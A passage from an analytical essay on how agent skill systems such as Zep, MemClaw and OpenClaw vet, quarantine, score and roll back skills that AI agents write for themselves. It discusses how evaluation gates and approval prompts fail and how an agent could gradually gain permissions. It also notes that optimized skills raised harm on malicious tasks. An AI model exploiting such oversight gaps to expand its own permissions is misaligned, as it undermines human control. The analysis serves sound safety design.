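Gates that compare scores often accept changes that do nothing, as Zhou, Peng and colleagues found in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026). An agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks on every run, so two runs with the same skill tend to get slightly different scores, and the later score is as likely to be higher as lower. Zhou and colleagues simulated a gate that accepts any skill that beats its predecessor in one run on at most 30 tasks. When the new skill was an exact copy of the old one, the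 gate accepted it 24 to 41% of the time. A company using such a gate would add many of its agents' pointless rewrites to the library, each with a test result in its favor.

They also tried SkillOpt and two other optimizers on long tasks, such as repairing a computer system or handling a customer's request. Each optimizer started from the same hand-written skill. With one of the two models, the reported gains from SkillOpt and another optimizer were 3 to 17 points on the tasks used for selection. On new tasks, the 16 skills from all the optimizers and both models scored on average only 0.1 points higher than the skill they started from.

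The same thing seems to have happened in Ma and colleagues' nightly records. In the safety category, SkillClaw accepted changes on each of the first three nights, and the score stayed at 24%. On the fourth night it had no new skill to test. It retested the existing skills and reported the higher score, 32%, from then on, so the category's whole gain appeared on a night when no skill had changed. In search tasks, 4.55 of the 11.82 points gained appeared the same way. Ma and colleagues argue that the shared skills can't get worse, because only improvements enter the library, but this is true only if the test can distinguish an improvement from a lucky run.

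The simplest remedy is to require a skill to win twice. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, this lowered the pass rate for unchanged skills to 6–17%, but it kept only 55–94% of edits that truly solved two more of the selection tasks. A company could also use more test tasks, though this would cost more.

Yang and colleagues' large gains still hold, since they measured them on tasks that the gate had never used. They also compared their skills mainly with having no skill, whereas Zhou and colleagues started from a skill that was already useful. When Zhou and colleagues started from only three words, SkillOpt raised one model's success on business workflows by 18.3 points, to about the level reached by starting from the hand-written skill. Tests seem to detect big improvements well but small ones poorly, and most of the patches an agent makes to a working skill are probably small.

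### How Zep admits a skill

Zep relies on evidence from completed work instead of a trial run. If the accountant's company used it, each monthly reconciliation would leave a trace, a record of the agent's steps and the reported outcome. A reported success can support a new skill only if it is independently verified by a registered tool or outside system, or by a person with permission to verify outcomes, such as the accountant. If an attempt fails and a retry succeeds, Zep counts them as one piece of evidence.

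A model called the Reflector then drafts a skill. Every claim in the draft must cite an event in a trace, and ordinary code checks that the event exists. The line about the 5,000 limit would cite the moment the accountant corrected the agent. Failed attempts can support a warning but not a step of the procedure.

Next, a scanner looks for names, passwords, private addresses and instructions that came from a tool's output. If the draft passes, a model called the Curator checks whether the cited events support each claim. It also compares the draft with existing skills, so that a weaker rewrite doesn't replace one that works. Chalef and colleagues separated the Curator's role from the writer's because checking a claim is a narrower job than writing a procedure. A company can use a different model for each role, which makes them less likely to make the same mistake.

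Zep turns the approved draft into a SKILL.md package and scans it again. The package is now a candidate, which agents can't find in a search. Zep checks the evidence, the conditions for using the skill and any conflicts with other skills, and a candidate that fails any of these checks waits for a person. By default, the rest become active at once, although new skills start with a low search rank. Under manual approval, a person must accept each one. A company can also mix the two, for example by allowing automatic approval only for certain kinds of task.

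Zep never runs the candidate, because it would need a sandbox and login details for every customer's software. A customer can require tests, but has to run them in its own environment and report the results to Zep. A candidate that fails a test is rejected, and one with a missing result stays out of use. If the customer requires no tests, a skill can go live before any agent has followed it. The evidence shows that the original work succeeded, but it doesn't show that an agent following the written skill will succeed too.

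The invoice skill would probably be admitted. The accountant finished the work successfully, and the correction supports the line about 5,000. Zep tells the Reflector to replace details of a single case, such as names, with placeholders, but the 5,000 limit applied to every invoice in the records.

How far the mistake spread would depend on how the company had set up its agents. Each deployed agent has its own library in Zep, and a person has to approve sharing a skill with another agent. London would have the skill immediately if the whole finance department used one agent, but if Dublin and London had separate agents, someone would have to approve sharing it first.

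### What Zep's results show

In Zep's main experiments, a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, did tasks in bank customer service, programming with everyday apps, and business operations under written policies. Zep made skills from the model's verified successes, and three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without those skills. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 points.

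This would help a company that pays for an expensive model once and a cheap one afterwards. But the cheaper models were repeating the tasks from which Zep had made the skills, so the main results are little evidence of how the skills would perform on new tasks. On the banking tasks, the gain was 17.0 points for tasks the strong model had completed in all four attempts and only 0.6 points for tasks it had never completed.

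A smaller experiment did use new tasks. Zep made skills from the runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on household games in ALFWorld, then tested the same model on games in rooms that had not appeared in those runs. With the skills, its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when the prompt contained one fixed example, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the type of game. This is good evidence that skills can carry over to new cases, at least when the cases are as alike as these games, which came in only six types.

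No comparison isolates the effect of Zep's gates. Each one compares admitted skills with no skills, so the gain could have been the same or larger if Zep had admitted everything. Chalef and colleagues would have to run the rejected skills too to find out. Yang and colleagues' main experiments also don't test SkillOpt without its gate, and Ma and colleagues say that validation makes performance more stable but don't report a run without it. The closest evidence is indirect: when SkillOpt's optimizer was no longer shown its rejected edits, scores fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points, which suggests that the gate's decisions at least contain useful information.

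Some faulty skills got through Zep's checks. In one programming scenario, one version of a task concerned songs that a user had "liked and downloaded", and another concerned songs "liked or downloaded". Zep merged them into a skill with only one of these rules, and two of the nine combinations of model and effort then did worse on that scenario than they had without skills. As with the invoice skill, the rule was correct for the case it came from.

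### MemClaw's three states

MemClaw also collects procedures from agents' work, but by default a human reviews them after the automatic checks. Its Forge component drafts skills as "candidates", which agents can't see. A candidate becomes "staged" after passing six checks, then waits in an inbox for an administrator. Once the administrator approves it and a final scan is clean, it becomes "active" and agents receive it.

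The six checks concern where the skill came from and whether it is still current:

- at least three pieces of work support it
- they come from at least three different agents
- the work is no more than 14 days old
- an administrator has not recently rejected the same pattern
- the scan is clean
- if the skill is an update, the version it revises has not changed

None of MemClaw's six checks runs the skill. If MemClaw lacks the information to decide a check, it counts the check as failed. A company can change the first three thresholds and can also let skills that pass all six checks become active without review.

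Asking for three different agents is a sensible way to catch personal habits. The invoice procedure would fail this check because only the accountant's agent has used it. If colleagues with different limits had done similar work, Forge would have records of several limits and might detect that the limit varies. But work by three accountants in the Dublin office with the same limit would not show this.

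An agent can also write a skill to MemClaw directly. The skill then skips the candidate stage and becomes staged, so it goes to the administrator even if only one agent has ever used it. All of this requires the company to turn on a feature called Skill Factory, which is off by default. Without it, MemClaw applies none of these checks and shows every stored skill to agents.

### What a passing result leaves out

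Passing a test shows only that a skill does well on what the test measures. Mao and colleagues tried 21 combinations of agents and methods for improving skills, including SkillClaw and SkillOpt. The skills made agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but also increased the harm agents did on malicious tasks in 17. A gate that scored only usefulness would have approved many of these changes.

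A gate can miss rising costs in the same way. The 16 skills in Zhou and colleagues' study made agents read about 16% more input tokens. The optimizers kept adding rules, about half of which told the agent to recheck its work, and each extra step sent the whole conversation to the model again. The gate measured only success, and the edits it kept raised costs about as often as the ones it rejected.

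A good result with one model may also not hold for another. Yang and colleagues found that skills developed for one model still helped other models more than having no skill. Zhou and colleagues used a harder baseline, the hand-written skill from which the optimizers had started. When they moved three customer-service skills from one model to another, all three did worse than that baseline.

A company can score harm and cost as well as success, and Zhou and colleagues suggest penalizing each edit for the extra steps it causes. But every added requirement also excludes useful skills. Of 59 edits in their study, only 5 maintained the success rate without adding tokens.

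A harder problem arises when the same agent writes the skill and its tests. The accountant's agent would probably write tests with invoices in euros and the accountant's own limit. The skill would pass every time because the tests would share its assumptions. Using another model as the judge helps only a little if it reads the same records, which don't show that the limit is specific to one person.

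The best reply is that somebody else should write the tests. The manager in accounts payable could write one in which a junior colleague with a limit of 1,000 submits an invoice for 3,200, and the agent has to send it to a manager. Software could then run this test on every new version of the invoice skill, and on any other skill that approves payments. The manager would only have to think of the case once, instead of checking every draft for a missing word. The company would still need someone to write such tests for each kind of work.

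People also can't review only the exceptions if the checks don't recognize them. Most of these systems wouldn't flag the invoice skill, so nobody would send it to a manager. Zep offers a cruder option that would work here, which is to require human approval for every skill that uses particular tools, whatever the checks find. If the payment system is one of those tools, a person will have to approve the invoice skill before it goes live.

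## Quarantine, probation and trust tiers

The invoice skill could pass most of the gates described so far, and the first sign of trouble will probably appear in its users' work. Supporters of probation conclude that a check before release can decide only whether a skill may enter use. How far a company trusts the skill after that should depend on what happens when people use it.

A well-known backdoor in xz, an open-source package of compression software, came to light only through use. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing over several weeks that logins on machines running Debian, a free operating system, took up a lot of processor time, which turned out to be caused by the backdoor. One part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged releases, so anyone who read the project's public source code would have missed that part.

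### Two meanings of quarantine

Quarantine can mean a fixed waiting period for every new skill or version. It can also mean a hold on a particular skill that looks suspicious.

PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, puts suspicious projects on hold. Nobody can install a held project and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it later. Before PyPI had holds, administrators had little choice but to delete a suspicious project, which is very hard to reverse. According to *Project Quarantine* (2024), administrators held about 140 projects between August and December 2024. They removed all but one, which they released after its owner fixed a breach of the rule against deliberately unreadable code. Nearly every hold was therefore justified, but the administrators were acting on reports of malware. A company that holds skills on weaker evidence, such as a dip in their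 success rate, should expect more false alarms.

Zep, the service that builds skills from records of agents' work, can also put a skill on hold when new evidence contradicts it. Zep can record a conflict and leave the skill out of search results until something resolves the conflict. Suppose Dublin and London share one Zep library, and a London manager corrects an agent that has marked an invoice for £4,800 as ready for payment. The record of that correction contradicts the skill's line about 5,000, which could be enough for a hold.

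A hold can take effect within minutes, but only after somebody notices a problem. A waiting period doesn't require anyone to suspect a problem, but it helps only if someone examines the skill before the period ends.

### Package cooldowns

The best evidence on waiting periods comes from public software packages. Attackers sometimes steal a maintainer's login and publish a malicious version of a popular package, which many other projects then install automatically. A cooldown setting makes an installer ignore any version less than, say, seven days old, in the hope that someone will have discovered the attack by then.

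Cooldowns, which delay the use of new releases, mostly work against attacks that use stolen credentials. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 such attacks, which produced 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 40. William Woodruff had earlier examined ten attacks and found that eight had windows of opportunity shorter than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Both counts probably overstate the benefit of cooldowns a little, because they exclude undiscovered attacks.

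Discovering malicious packages depends on other people. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that people normally install 15 to 20 million times a week. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, and PyPI placed a hold about 72 minutes later. By then people had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, and 13 users had reported them. PyPI also works with security researchers who regularly scan its packages. Reports from a trusted group of these researchers triggered an automatic hold on telnyx, another package in the same series of attacks, less than four hours after upload. In its review of the previous year, PyPI (2025) said it had handled 66% of malware reports within 4 hours and 92% within 24.

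Renovate, a tool that updates packages automatically, introduced a cooldown in 2019 because package authors could withdraw a new release within 72 hours, which broke projects that had already adopted it. Security later became the main reason for cooldowns. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, a similar tool from GitHub. Of these, 135 adopted its cooldown in the first ten months. Of the general delays that projects set, 64.3% were seven days. The study did not measure whether the delays had stopped any attacks.

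Waiting works much better against sabotage than against honest mistakes. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that vulnerabilities in npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable release and a public warning. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* notes that accidentally insecure code would clear any cooldown. The error in the invoice skill is an honest mistake, so a week in quarantine would probably leave the 5,000 in place.

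Cooldowns may also be unfair. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait depend on others to install the bad version and get hacked. If everybody had waited seven days, the 13 users who reported the bad LiteLLM release would not have installed it yet, though researchers who scan packages would still have seen it. The essay instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds back every new release for a few days so that scanners and volunteers can examine it. Maintainers would also get a notice, which could stop many attacks because they usually didn't know a release was coming.

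The essay extends this proposal to agent skills, with two reviews during the wait. Moderators would look for attacks, and each agent's owner would check its uploads for passwords or other secrets.

### Debian's timed migration

Debian has run a queue of this kind for decades. New versions first enter a collection called unstable, and scripts later move them to another called testing. Each version must wait 10, 5 or 2 days, depending on the urgency of the upload. It must also build on every type of computer the package previously supported and introduce no new bugs serious enough to block a release. Debian (2023) told one packager that a single unfinished automatic test blocks a package, even after the required wait.

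The wait can be short. Debian's *News for package xz-utils* shows two versions of xz moving to testing in 2026 after three and four days. But even security fixes must wait at least two days, and sometimes longer, according to the Debian Wiki.

The xz backdoor got through the timed wait in this process. Debian's *DSA-5649-1* lists compromised versions in testing as well as unstable, the earliest uploaded on February 1, 2024, eight weeks before Freund's report. But Debian knew of no affected version in its stable release, the one meant for general use. Freund was running an early version and found the backdoor before it reached most users. This is an argument for letting a small group use a new version of a skill for some time before everyone gets it.

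### What a wait can find inside a company

Most of this protection disappears when a company quarantines its own skills. Outside researchers don't scan its private library, and no strangers install the skill early and complain. If nobody uses the invoice skill during its week in quarantine, the company will learn nothing new unless a colleague reads the file or an updated scanner finds something the old one missed. Advance notice of the promotion would still help. If the accountant hears on Wednesday that the skill will reach London on Monday, the accountant has time to object that it was meant only for Dublin. For skills taken from a public registry, a cooldown should work much as it does for packages, because outsiders examine those skills.

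A period of limited use reveals more than an idle wait. If a fault appears in each use with probability $p$, and the uses are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ uses is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Each invoice counts as one use. At an exchange rate of 0.87, Dublin's limit is worth £4,350, so in London the skill wrongly passes invoices between £4,350 and £5,000. If one invoice in a hundred falls in that range, 50 invoices have a 39% chance of including at least one, and London would have to process 299 for a 95% chance. A fault that affects one invoice in five has an 89% chance of appearing within the first ten. In Tokyo, where nearly every invoice would go to the manager, the first one or two would probably reveal the fault.

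Somebody also has to notice the error, which is much less likely in London than in Tokyo. If people in London notice only one error in ten, the effective $p$ there falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of discovery after 50 invoices drops from 39% to about 5%.

In Dublin, $p$ is zero as long as the accountant is the only user and keeps the same limit. The accountant could process invoices for years without revealing the fault. A probation period should therefore include people whose work differs from the author's. The company would learn more from having one colleague in London and one junior colleague in Dublin use the skill than from another year of the accountant's use.

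### How Zep scores a skill

Zep gives each skill one of three trust tiers. A skill is provisional when one piece of successful work supports it and corroborated when at least two do. It becomes established when its trust value, a score based on later use, reaches a preset threshold.

The second tier is easy to reach. Zep counts pieces of work, not people, so the accountant's own reconciliation the following month could qualify the invoice skill as corroborated. MemClaw is stricter and requires three different agents.

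The trust value depends on trials. A trial is a use of the skill that ended in independently confirmed success or failure. Zep requires the same confirmation for the work behind a new skill. Abandoned tasks don't count as trials, and neither does finding a skill in a search without using it.

Five successes in five trials are a success rate of 100%, but they are weak evidence that the sixth will succeed. Chalef and colleagues therefore use the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard statistical range for the true success rate that is wider when there are fewer trials. For $s$ successes in $t$ trials, with $\hat p = s/t$ and $z = 1.96$, the trust value is

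$$L=\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2t}-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{t}+\frac{z^2}{4t^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{t}}$$

If there are no failures, this simplifies to $t/(t+3.84)$.

| Trials | Successes | Trust value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.76 |
| 35 | 35 | 0.90 |

After one failure in 20 trials, a skill needs about a dozen more successes in a row to return to 0.84. Chalef and colleagues don't give a threshold for becoming established. If a company set it at 0.90 and counted each monthly reconciliation as one trial, the invoice skill would need almost three years without a failure to reach it.

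Zep uses another number, the search weight, to order search results:

$$w=\frac{k\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}+s}{k+t}$$

$n$ is the number of pieces of work that support the skill, and $k$ determines how slowly the weight moves away from its starting value. Chalef and colleagues don't give a value for $k$, so this example uses 4. A new skill supported by one piece of work starts at 0.50. One success raises it to 0.60, and one failure lowers it to 0.40. If $k$ were 20, the same results would move the weight only to 0.52 or 0.48.

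Search multiplies this weight by a score for how well the skill's name, description and conditions of use match the request. Suppose the invoice skill has a match score of 10 and, after a failure, a weight of 0.40. A rival skill with a match score of 6 and a weight of 0.75 would come first, by 4.5 to 4.0. With no rival, the invoice skill comes first even with a very low weight, so a low weight protects people from a bad skill only if the library has a better one. A finance department probably has just one skill for matching invoices.

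Chalef and colleagues also describe no difference between what an agent may do with a provisional skill and with an established one, so "provisional" sounds more restrictive than it is. Their main experiments don't test the tiers or the search weight, because the agents chose from a frozen list of skills instead of searching for them.

### Tiers that limit what a skill may do

A trust tier can also control how an agent uses a skill. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, propose four tiers:

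1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
2. The agent reads the instructions but can't yet act on them.
3. The agent can act, but a person approves each action or the agent works in a sandbox.
4. The agent acts without approval for each action, within preset limits and under monitoring.

Untrusted skills start in the first tier. The second tier requires software that blocks the agent's tools, because an agent that has read a skill's instructions may otherwise follow them. A skill that proves reliable over multiple uses in the third tier may move to the fourth, and a single safety violation should move it back down. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many uses are enough, and they have not tested the scheme.

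If the invoice skill were in the third tier, the London colleague would be asked to approve marking a £4,800 invoice as ready, and could refuse. But most requests would be correct, so after approving forty in a row, the colleague may have stopped reading them, and those approvals would make the skill look ready for promotion.

The rule about safety violations corrects a weakness in Zep's score, which counts every failure equally, whether an agent leaves a column blank or releases a wrong payment. Jiang and colleagues are right to treat the payment differently, since forty good months don't make up for a large sum sent to the wrong place. But someone still has to recognize the violation, and monitoring could easily record the £4,800 invoice as a success because the invoice skill stays within every software permission.

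A skill's usage record must also be hard to fake. Jiang and colleagues report that the most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, had nine vulnerabilities and owed its rank partly to 4,000 faked downloads. Confirmed results are a safer basis for promotion than popularity.

### Metere's four levels

Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that a person who has to approve every irreversible action an agent takes, such as sending an email or making a payment, will soon approve everything without reading it. Metere proposes asking for approval less often when the agent uses a skill that someone has verified.

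| Level | Evidence required | What happens before an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None; this is the default | A person decides each time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within a declared list | Listed actions go ahead; unlisted ones may go to a person |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test involving agents that try to cause damage | The same, with a running check of the log against actual changes |
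| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its list | The same as for tested skills |

Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration. The paper is also inconsistent about unlisted actions, since in another passage the software refuses them outright. Reversible actions need no approval at any level, because the software can undo them by itself.

To reach the tested level, a skill must leave a log that matches what happened. Every change in a set of files must correspond to an action logged as approved and completed, and every such action must correspond to a change. In 27,000 simulations run by Metere, this check caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. The result is less impressive because the planted faults were all of the four kinds the check is designed to find.

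The check doesn't examine the content of a change, as Metere acknowledges. The invoice skill would pass, since the log would show that the agent marked an invoice as ready and the accounting system's records would match. Promotion could even remove a safeguard. A finance director's agent has to ask before it releases a payment while the skill is unverified, but it can release payments without asking once a signer has accepted them as one of the skill's listed actions.

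### Earned scores and fixed levels

Metere rejects trust scores that rise gradually, because an agent could "argue itself into permission gradients" and gain a little more freedom each time. A fixed level requires a definite decision, which others can inspect and revoke. The company, or testing software acting for it, sets the level before a session begins, and nothing during the session can raise it. An edited skill must be verified again.

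This argument is strongest where an agent can influence its own record. An agent that reports its own successes could soon earn a high score. Zep prevents this by counting only confirmed outcomes. But Zep gives easy and difficult tasks equal weight, so a skill could become established by processing 35 small invoices and then handle a very large one with the same standing.

Fixed levels respond poorly to evidence that a skill is faulty. If London found three errors in the first week, the skill would keep its level until a person reviewed the complaints and lowered it. Metere's software aborts a session if the log and the actual changes disagree, but these errors wouldn't cause a disagreement.

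A company can combine the two approaches. Software could lower a skill's level as soon as someone confirms a serious error, while only a person could raise it, between sessions and after reviewing the record. For the invoice skill, the company might require 35 confirmed successes from at least three offices before the head of accounts payable considers letting it make payments without approval of each one. Most of Metere's objection would no longer apply, because a person would make the decision, using the score as evidence. The head of accounts payable would also know much more about the skill than a reviewer who sees it on the day the accountant submits it.

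### Skills that people seldom use

Some skills will never build up much of a record. A skill used only to close a company's books each year would take a decade to reach ten successes, which give a trust value of just 0.72. Chalef and colleagues recognize this problem, and Zep admits a skill after a single success because waiting for more could leave agents without the procedure for a long time, but it limits the skill to the tools and settings in which the work was done.

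Zep can also run a maintenance job that retires provisional skills nobody uses. This makes sense for abandoned shortcuts, but it could remove the year-end skill in November, just before anyone needs it. A company would have to exempt skills it knows are seasonal. Metere's levels suit rare skills better, because a signer can examine the year-end procedure, or a team can test it, before its first use. In Jiang and colleagues' scheme, a rare skill could stay in the third tier, where a person would have to approve each of its actions, but only for a few days a year.

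### Success without the skill's help

A skill may also have a good record without having helped much. On AppWorld, the benchmark of programming tasks with everyday apps that Chalef and colleagues used, the best setup with a cheaper model completed 92.7% of tasks without any skills. At that rate, a skill that did nothing would have a 47% chance of being present for ten successes in a row, which would give it a trust value of 0.72. With enough trials, its trust value would pass 0.90.

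A useful skill can have a low trust value if its tasks are hard. In bank customer service, skills raised one small model's pass rate from 13.1% to 21.6%. That is a considerable improvement, but the trust value of a skill with that record would eventually settle no higher than about 0.22. Because the trust value depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the skill, a company should not use the same threshold for every kind of work.

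Chalef and colleagues accept that only a controlled evaluation can show a skill's effect. A company could run one by withholding the skill from a random selection of tasks and comparing the results, but this takes many tasks when agents already do well. On AppWorld, skills raised one setup's pass rate from 92.7% to 98.0%. A company would need about 240 tasks with the skill and 240 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size with a standard statistical test. A busy customer service department could collect these in a few days, but the accountant, who does one reconciliation a month, would need 40 years.

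## Applying skills at once and undoing the bad ones

An accountant can usually tell within a month or two whether a skill gets in the way, even if measuring its effect would take 40 years. Some developers therefore let an agent use a new skill immediately and expect the agent's owner to undo it if it turns out badly. OpenClaw does this by default for skills its agents write, although it used to require approval first.

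### The case for having no gate

A gate mostly protects people who had no part in writing a skill, and a new agent-written skill usually has no such users. Only the accountant's agent loads the invoice skill, and only for the accountant's own work. Merge leaves private skills unreviewed for this reason. A mistake in a private skill is easy to reverse if the software has kept the previous version.

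A gate delays corrections as well as mistakes. Suppose a supplier redesigns its invoices and moves the purchase order number, but the invoice skill still sends the agent to the old place. An OpenClaw agent that discovers this is supposed to patch the skill immediately. If the patch had to wait for approval and the accountant forgot about it, the agent would look in the wrong place again next month while the fix sat in a list of drafts.

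Such lists are easy to forget. OpenClaw has an optional mode that saves drafts for the user to approve, but it doesn't announce new drafts, and once 50 are waiting, its background reviews save no more. If the user never opens the list, the agent largely stops learning. Prompts in the chat can be missed too. In an earlier version of OpenClaw, an approval prompt expired if the user didn't answer in time, and the proposal stayed pending.

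Using a skill is also a good way to test it when the user can judge the result. The accountant knows what a correct list of invoices looks like, so every reconciliation tests the skill on real data with little extra work. Someone who only reads a draft has to imagine how the agent will apply it. Holding the skill back doesn't make the agent's work safe either, because the agent will still match invoices next month, but with no record of the approval limit.

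### How OpenClaw tried both ways

In May 2026, OpenClaw's Skill Workshop, which manages agent-written skills, was an experimental plugin that users had to turn on. According to OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*, it could search the user's messages for phrases such as "from now on" and have a model read recent work for lessons. It turned what it found into proposals, which waited for approval unless the user had chosen automatic writing. OpenClaw advised against automatic writing if the agent often handled hostile web pages or email, or if a broad team shared the skills. On May 31, OpenClaw released a beta with new commands for reviewing proposals and with records for rolling them back.

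In a June blog post, OpenClaw argued for reviewing skills before using them, because a user can ignore a bad answer but a bad skill can affect later work. Each draft therefore stayed in PROPOSAL.md, which agents didn't run, until the user chose "Use it". The user could also choose "Tweak it" and talk the agent through a revision. OpenClaw considered this the most important step because drafts are often almost right.

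In July, OpenClaw's self-learning, in which the agent looks for lessons without being asked, was still off by default. If a user turned it on, each background review could create or revise one proposal but could not apply it. A more cautious user could leave it off and ask the Workshop to search past sessions instead. Each search covered up to 20 sessions and produced at most three proposals.

The default changed on August 30 with version 2026.8.1, which Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, called by far the largest update in the project's history. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, agents could now create and change their own skills directly in new installations and in existing ones whose owners had never chosen a setting. Owners who had chosen a setting kept it. The release also removed approval prompts that OpenClaw called redundant. The release notes don't explain the word,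 but presumably the prompts asked users to confirm a proposal they had just told the agent to apply. For people who still used review, the release made it stricter by limiting each approval to the exact revision the user had read, so any later revision had to be reviewed again.

Until at least mid-October, automatic mode in the default stable version made changes instantly without the easy reversal that is supposed to justify them. In September, according to OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings*, background changes left no snapshot of the earlier version and skipped the scan that proposals went through. OpenClaw told users to rely on backups. Repairs that the agent made during a conversation still got both the snapshot and the scan. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.3* also announced that each agent would keep its learned skills together across workspaces, the separate folders for its projects,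 so a faulty skill could follow the agent from one project to another.

A beta published on October 15 added the missing undo and removed proposals. OpenClaw now applied every learned change immediately and kept the previous version. A third-party guide warned users who had chosen to review proposals that the upgrade's repair command would turn off their self-learning without notice and move their waiting drafts to an archive folder. Turning learning off respected those users' choice more than switching them to automatic changes would have, but some of them may not have known why their agents had stopped learning.

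By late November, OpenClaw again offered a mode that saves drafts for review, though automatic mode is still the default. The repair command had also started moving the archived proposals into the new list.

The guide cites two pull requests for the October removal but gives no reason for it, and OpenClaw's current documentation explains neither the removal nor the return. Neither source reports how many proposals users rejected, how long drafts waited or how often people undid a change. Readers therefore can't tell whether the removal happened because users approved everything anyway, or the return because instant changes went wrong. The history shows what OpenClaw's developers preferred at different times, but very little about which arrangement worked better.

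### How a change happens now

OpenClaw now tries to keep each unprompted change small and easy to undo. A background review comes due after every ten model iterations and normally waits for 30 seconds without other activity, so that it never delays the user's work. Scheduled jobs and private "Incognito" sessions don't trigger one. OpenClaw gives the reviewing model a copy of the conversation but lets it use only the Workshop's tool. The model can't repeat the task or send a message, and it has to open an existing skill before changing it.

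A review may make only one change, and merging two overlapping skills counts as one. The reviewer may not save guesses, unresolved failures, temporary faults or claims that a tool doesn't work. These exclusions are sensible because an agent will reread the text for months. If the accounting system was down one morning, a line telling the agent to avoid it would do harm long after the system came back. The reviewer must also leave out secrets, and the Workshop doesn't save a file if its scanner finds a secret in it.

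After a change, the browser app shows a row labeled "Learned" with the skill's name and an Undo button. Messaging apps show no notice by default. Users can turn on a one-line notice that names the skill and gives a brief reason, except in Slack, where OpenClaw never posts one. People who use only Slack will therefore learn of a change only if they open the browser app or see the agent behave differently.

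Pressing Undo restores the version from before the review, or archives the skill if the review created it. The user can also say "undo" in the conversation or choose an earlier version from the skill's history. OpenClaw saves the current copy before each restoration, so the user can reverse an undo, but it keeps only the newest ten versions. If the agent patched the invoice skill every month, the accountant would lose the original within a year.

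Automatic mode also archives any learned skill that has been idle for 30 days, which can include skills used monthly. If the accountant reconciles invoices on the first of each month, the skill last used on July 1 will have been idle for 30 days on July 31, and OpenClaw may archive it the day before the accountant needs it. The accountant can restore it quickly, but first has to work out why the agent has started marking large invoices as ready again.

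Another automatic job shortens one very long skill a day, and OpenClaw does gate this job. A separate model call compares the shortened text with the original, rule by rule. If a rule is missing or weaker, the model that shortened the skill gets one chance to repair it. If a second comparison still finds a problem, OpenClaw keeps the original. Lessons from a conversation take effect without such a comparison, although they are more likely than a shortening to introduce a new rule.

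### Where the agent's freedom ends

The agent can make these changes only to its own collection. In the August release, OpenClaw's automatic learning could suggest improvements to skills that the user had written or that somebody else owned, but could not rewrite or remove them. No other agent sees the collection. According to the third-party guide to OpenClaw, to share a learned skill with another agent, the user copies it into a separate folder. The Workshop doesn't manage the skills in that folder, so its undo doesn't affect the copy.

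The rules are tighter when several people use one Gateway, the server program that runs OpenClaw's agents. Under OpenClaw's *Personal library authoring*, an agent can publish a skill to someone's personal library only in response to a current message from that person while they are signed in. Background reviews and scheduled jobs can't publish there, and unrequested improvements remain suggestions. Sharing the skill with the team is a separate step, and even then only an administrator can transfer its management from the author to the team.

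The accountant would therefore have to decide to share the invoice skill. That is more protection than Hermes gives when its agents save new skills straight into a common folder. But nobody else has to read the skill first, and the accountant is the person least likely to see anything wrong with the 5,000.

The protection also weakens if several people use the same agent. If the finance department used one OpenClaw agent, a lesson from the accountant's correction could apply to a colleague's invoices the same afternoon, without anyone choosing to share it. The colleague might not see the notice, because it appears in the accountant's conversation. Only the agent's owner can use the chat command that reverses an entire review.

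### Colleagues as the check

Under Anthropic's fully open posture for Claude, the same trust applies to a company library. There is no reviewer, so the company relies on colleagues to check each other's skills as they install and use them.

In a company of ten, this could work very well. The London colleague knows the accountant and can ask whose limit the 5,000 is. Under this setting, authors can't switch their skills on for everyone, so each person who installs a skill has a chance to read the file. That person is about to use the skill for real work, which is a better reason to read it carefully than being assigned it as one of dozens of reviews that week.

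A larger company has more people who could read a skill before installing it, but each has less reason to do so. Suppose anyone who reads the invoice skill has a 30% chance of recognizing the fault. If ten colleagues install it and each has a 30% chance of reading it first, the chance that at least one catches the fault is 61%. If forty people install it and each has only a 5% chance of reading it first, the chance falls to 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a library can gain users and still receive less scrutiny.

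The malicious versions of LiteLLM drew about one user report for every 9,000 downloads, which gives some idea of how seldom users report problems. Many of the downloads were probably automatic, so the rate among people who were paying attention must have been higher. But agents load skills automatically too, and a company with 200 employees can't count on having one who inspects everything without being asked.

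A colleague who finds the fault also needs a way to get it fixed. People who receive a shared skill in Claude can't edit it, so the London colleague has to tell the accountant. Someone in a hurry may correct only the one invoice, which leaves the skill faulty for everyone else. A fully open library therefore needs an obvious place to report faults and an author who responds, even though it needs no reviewer.

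### Whether anyone notices in time

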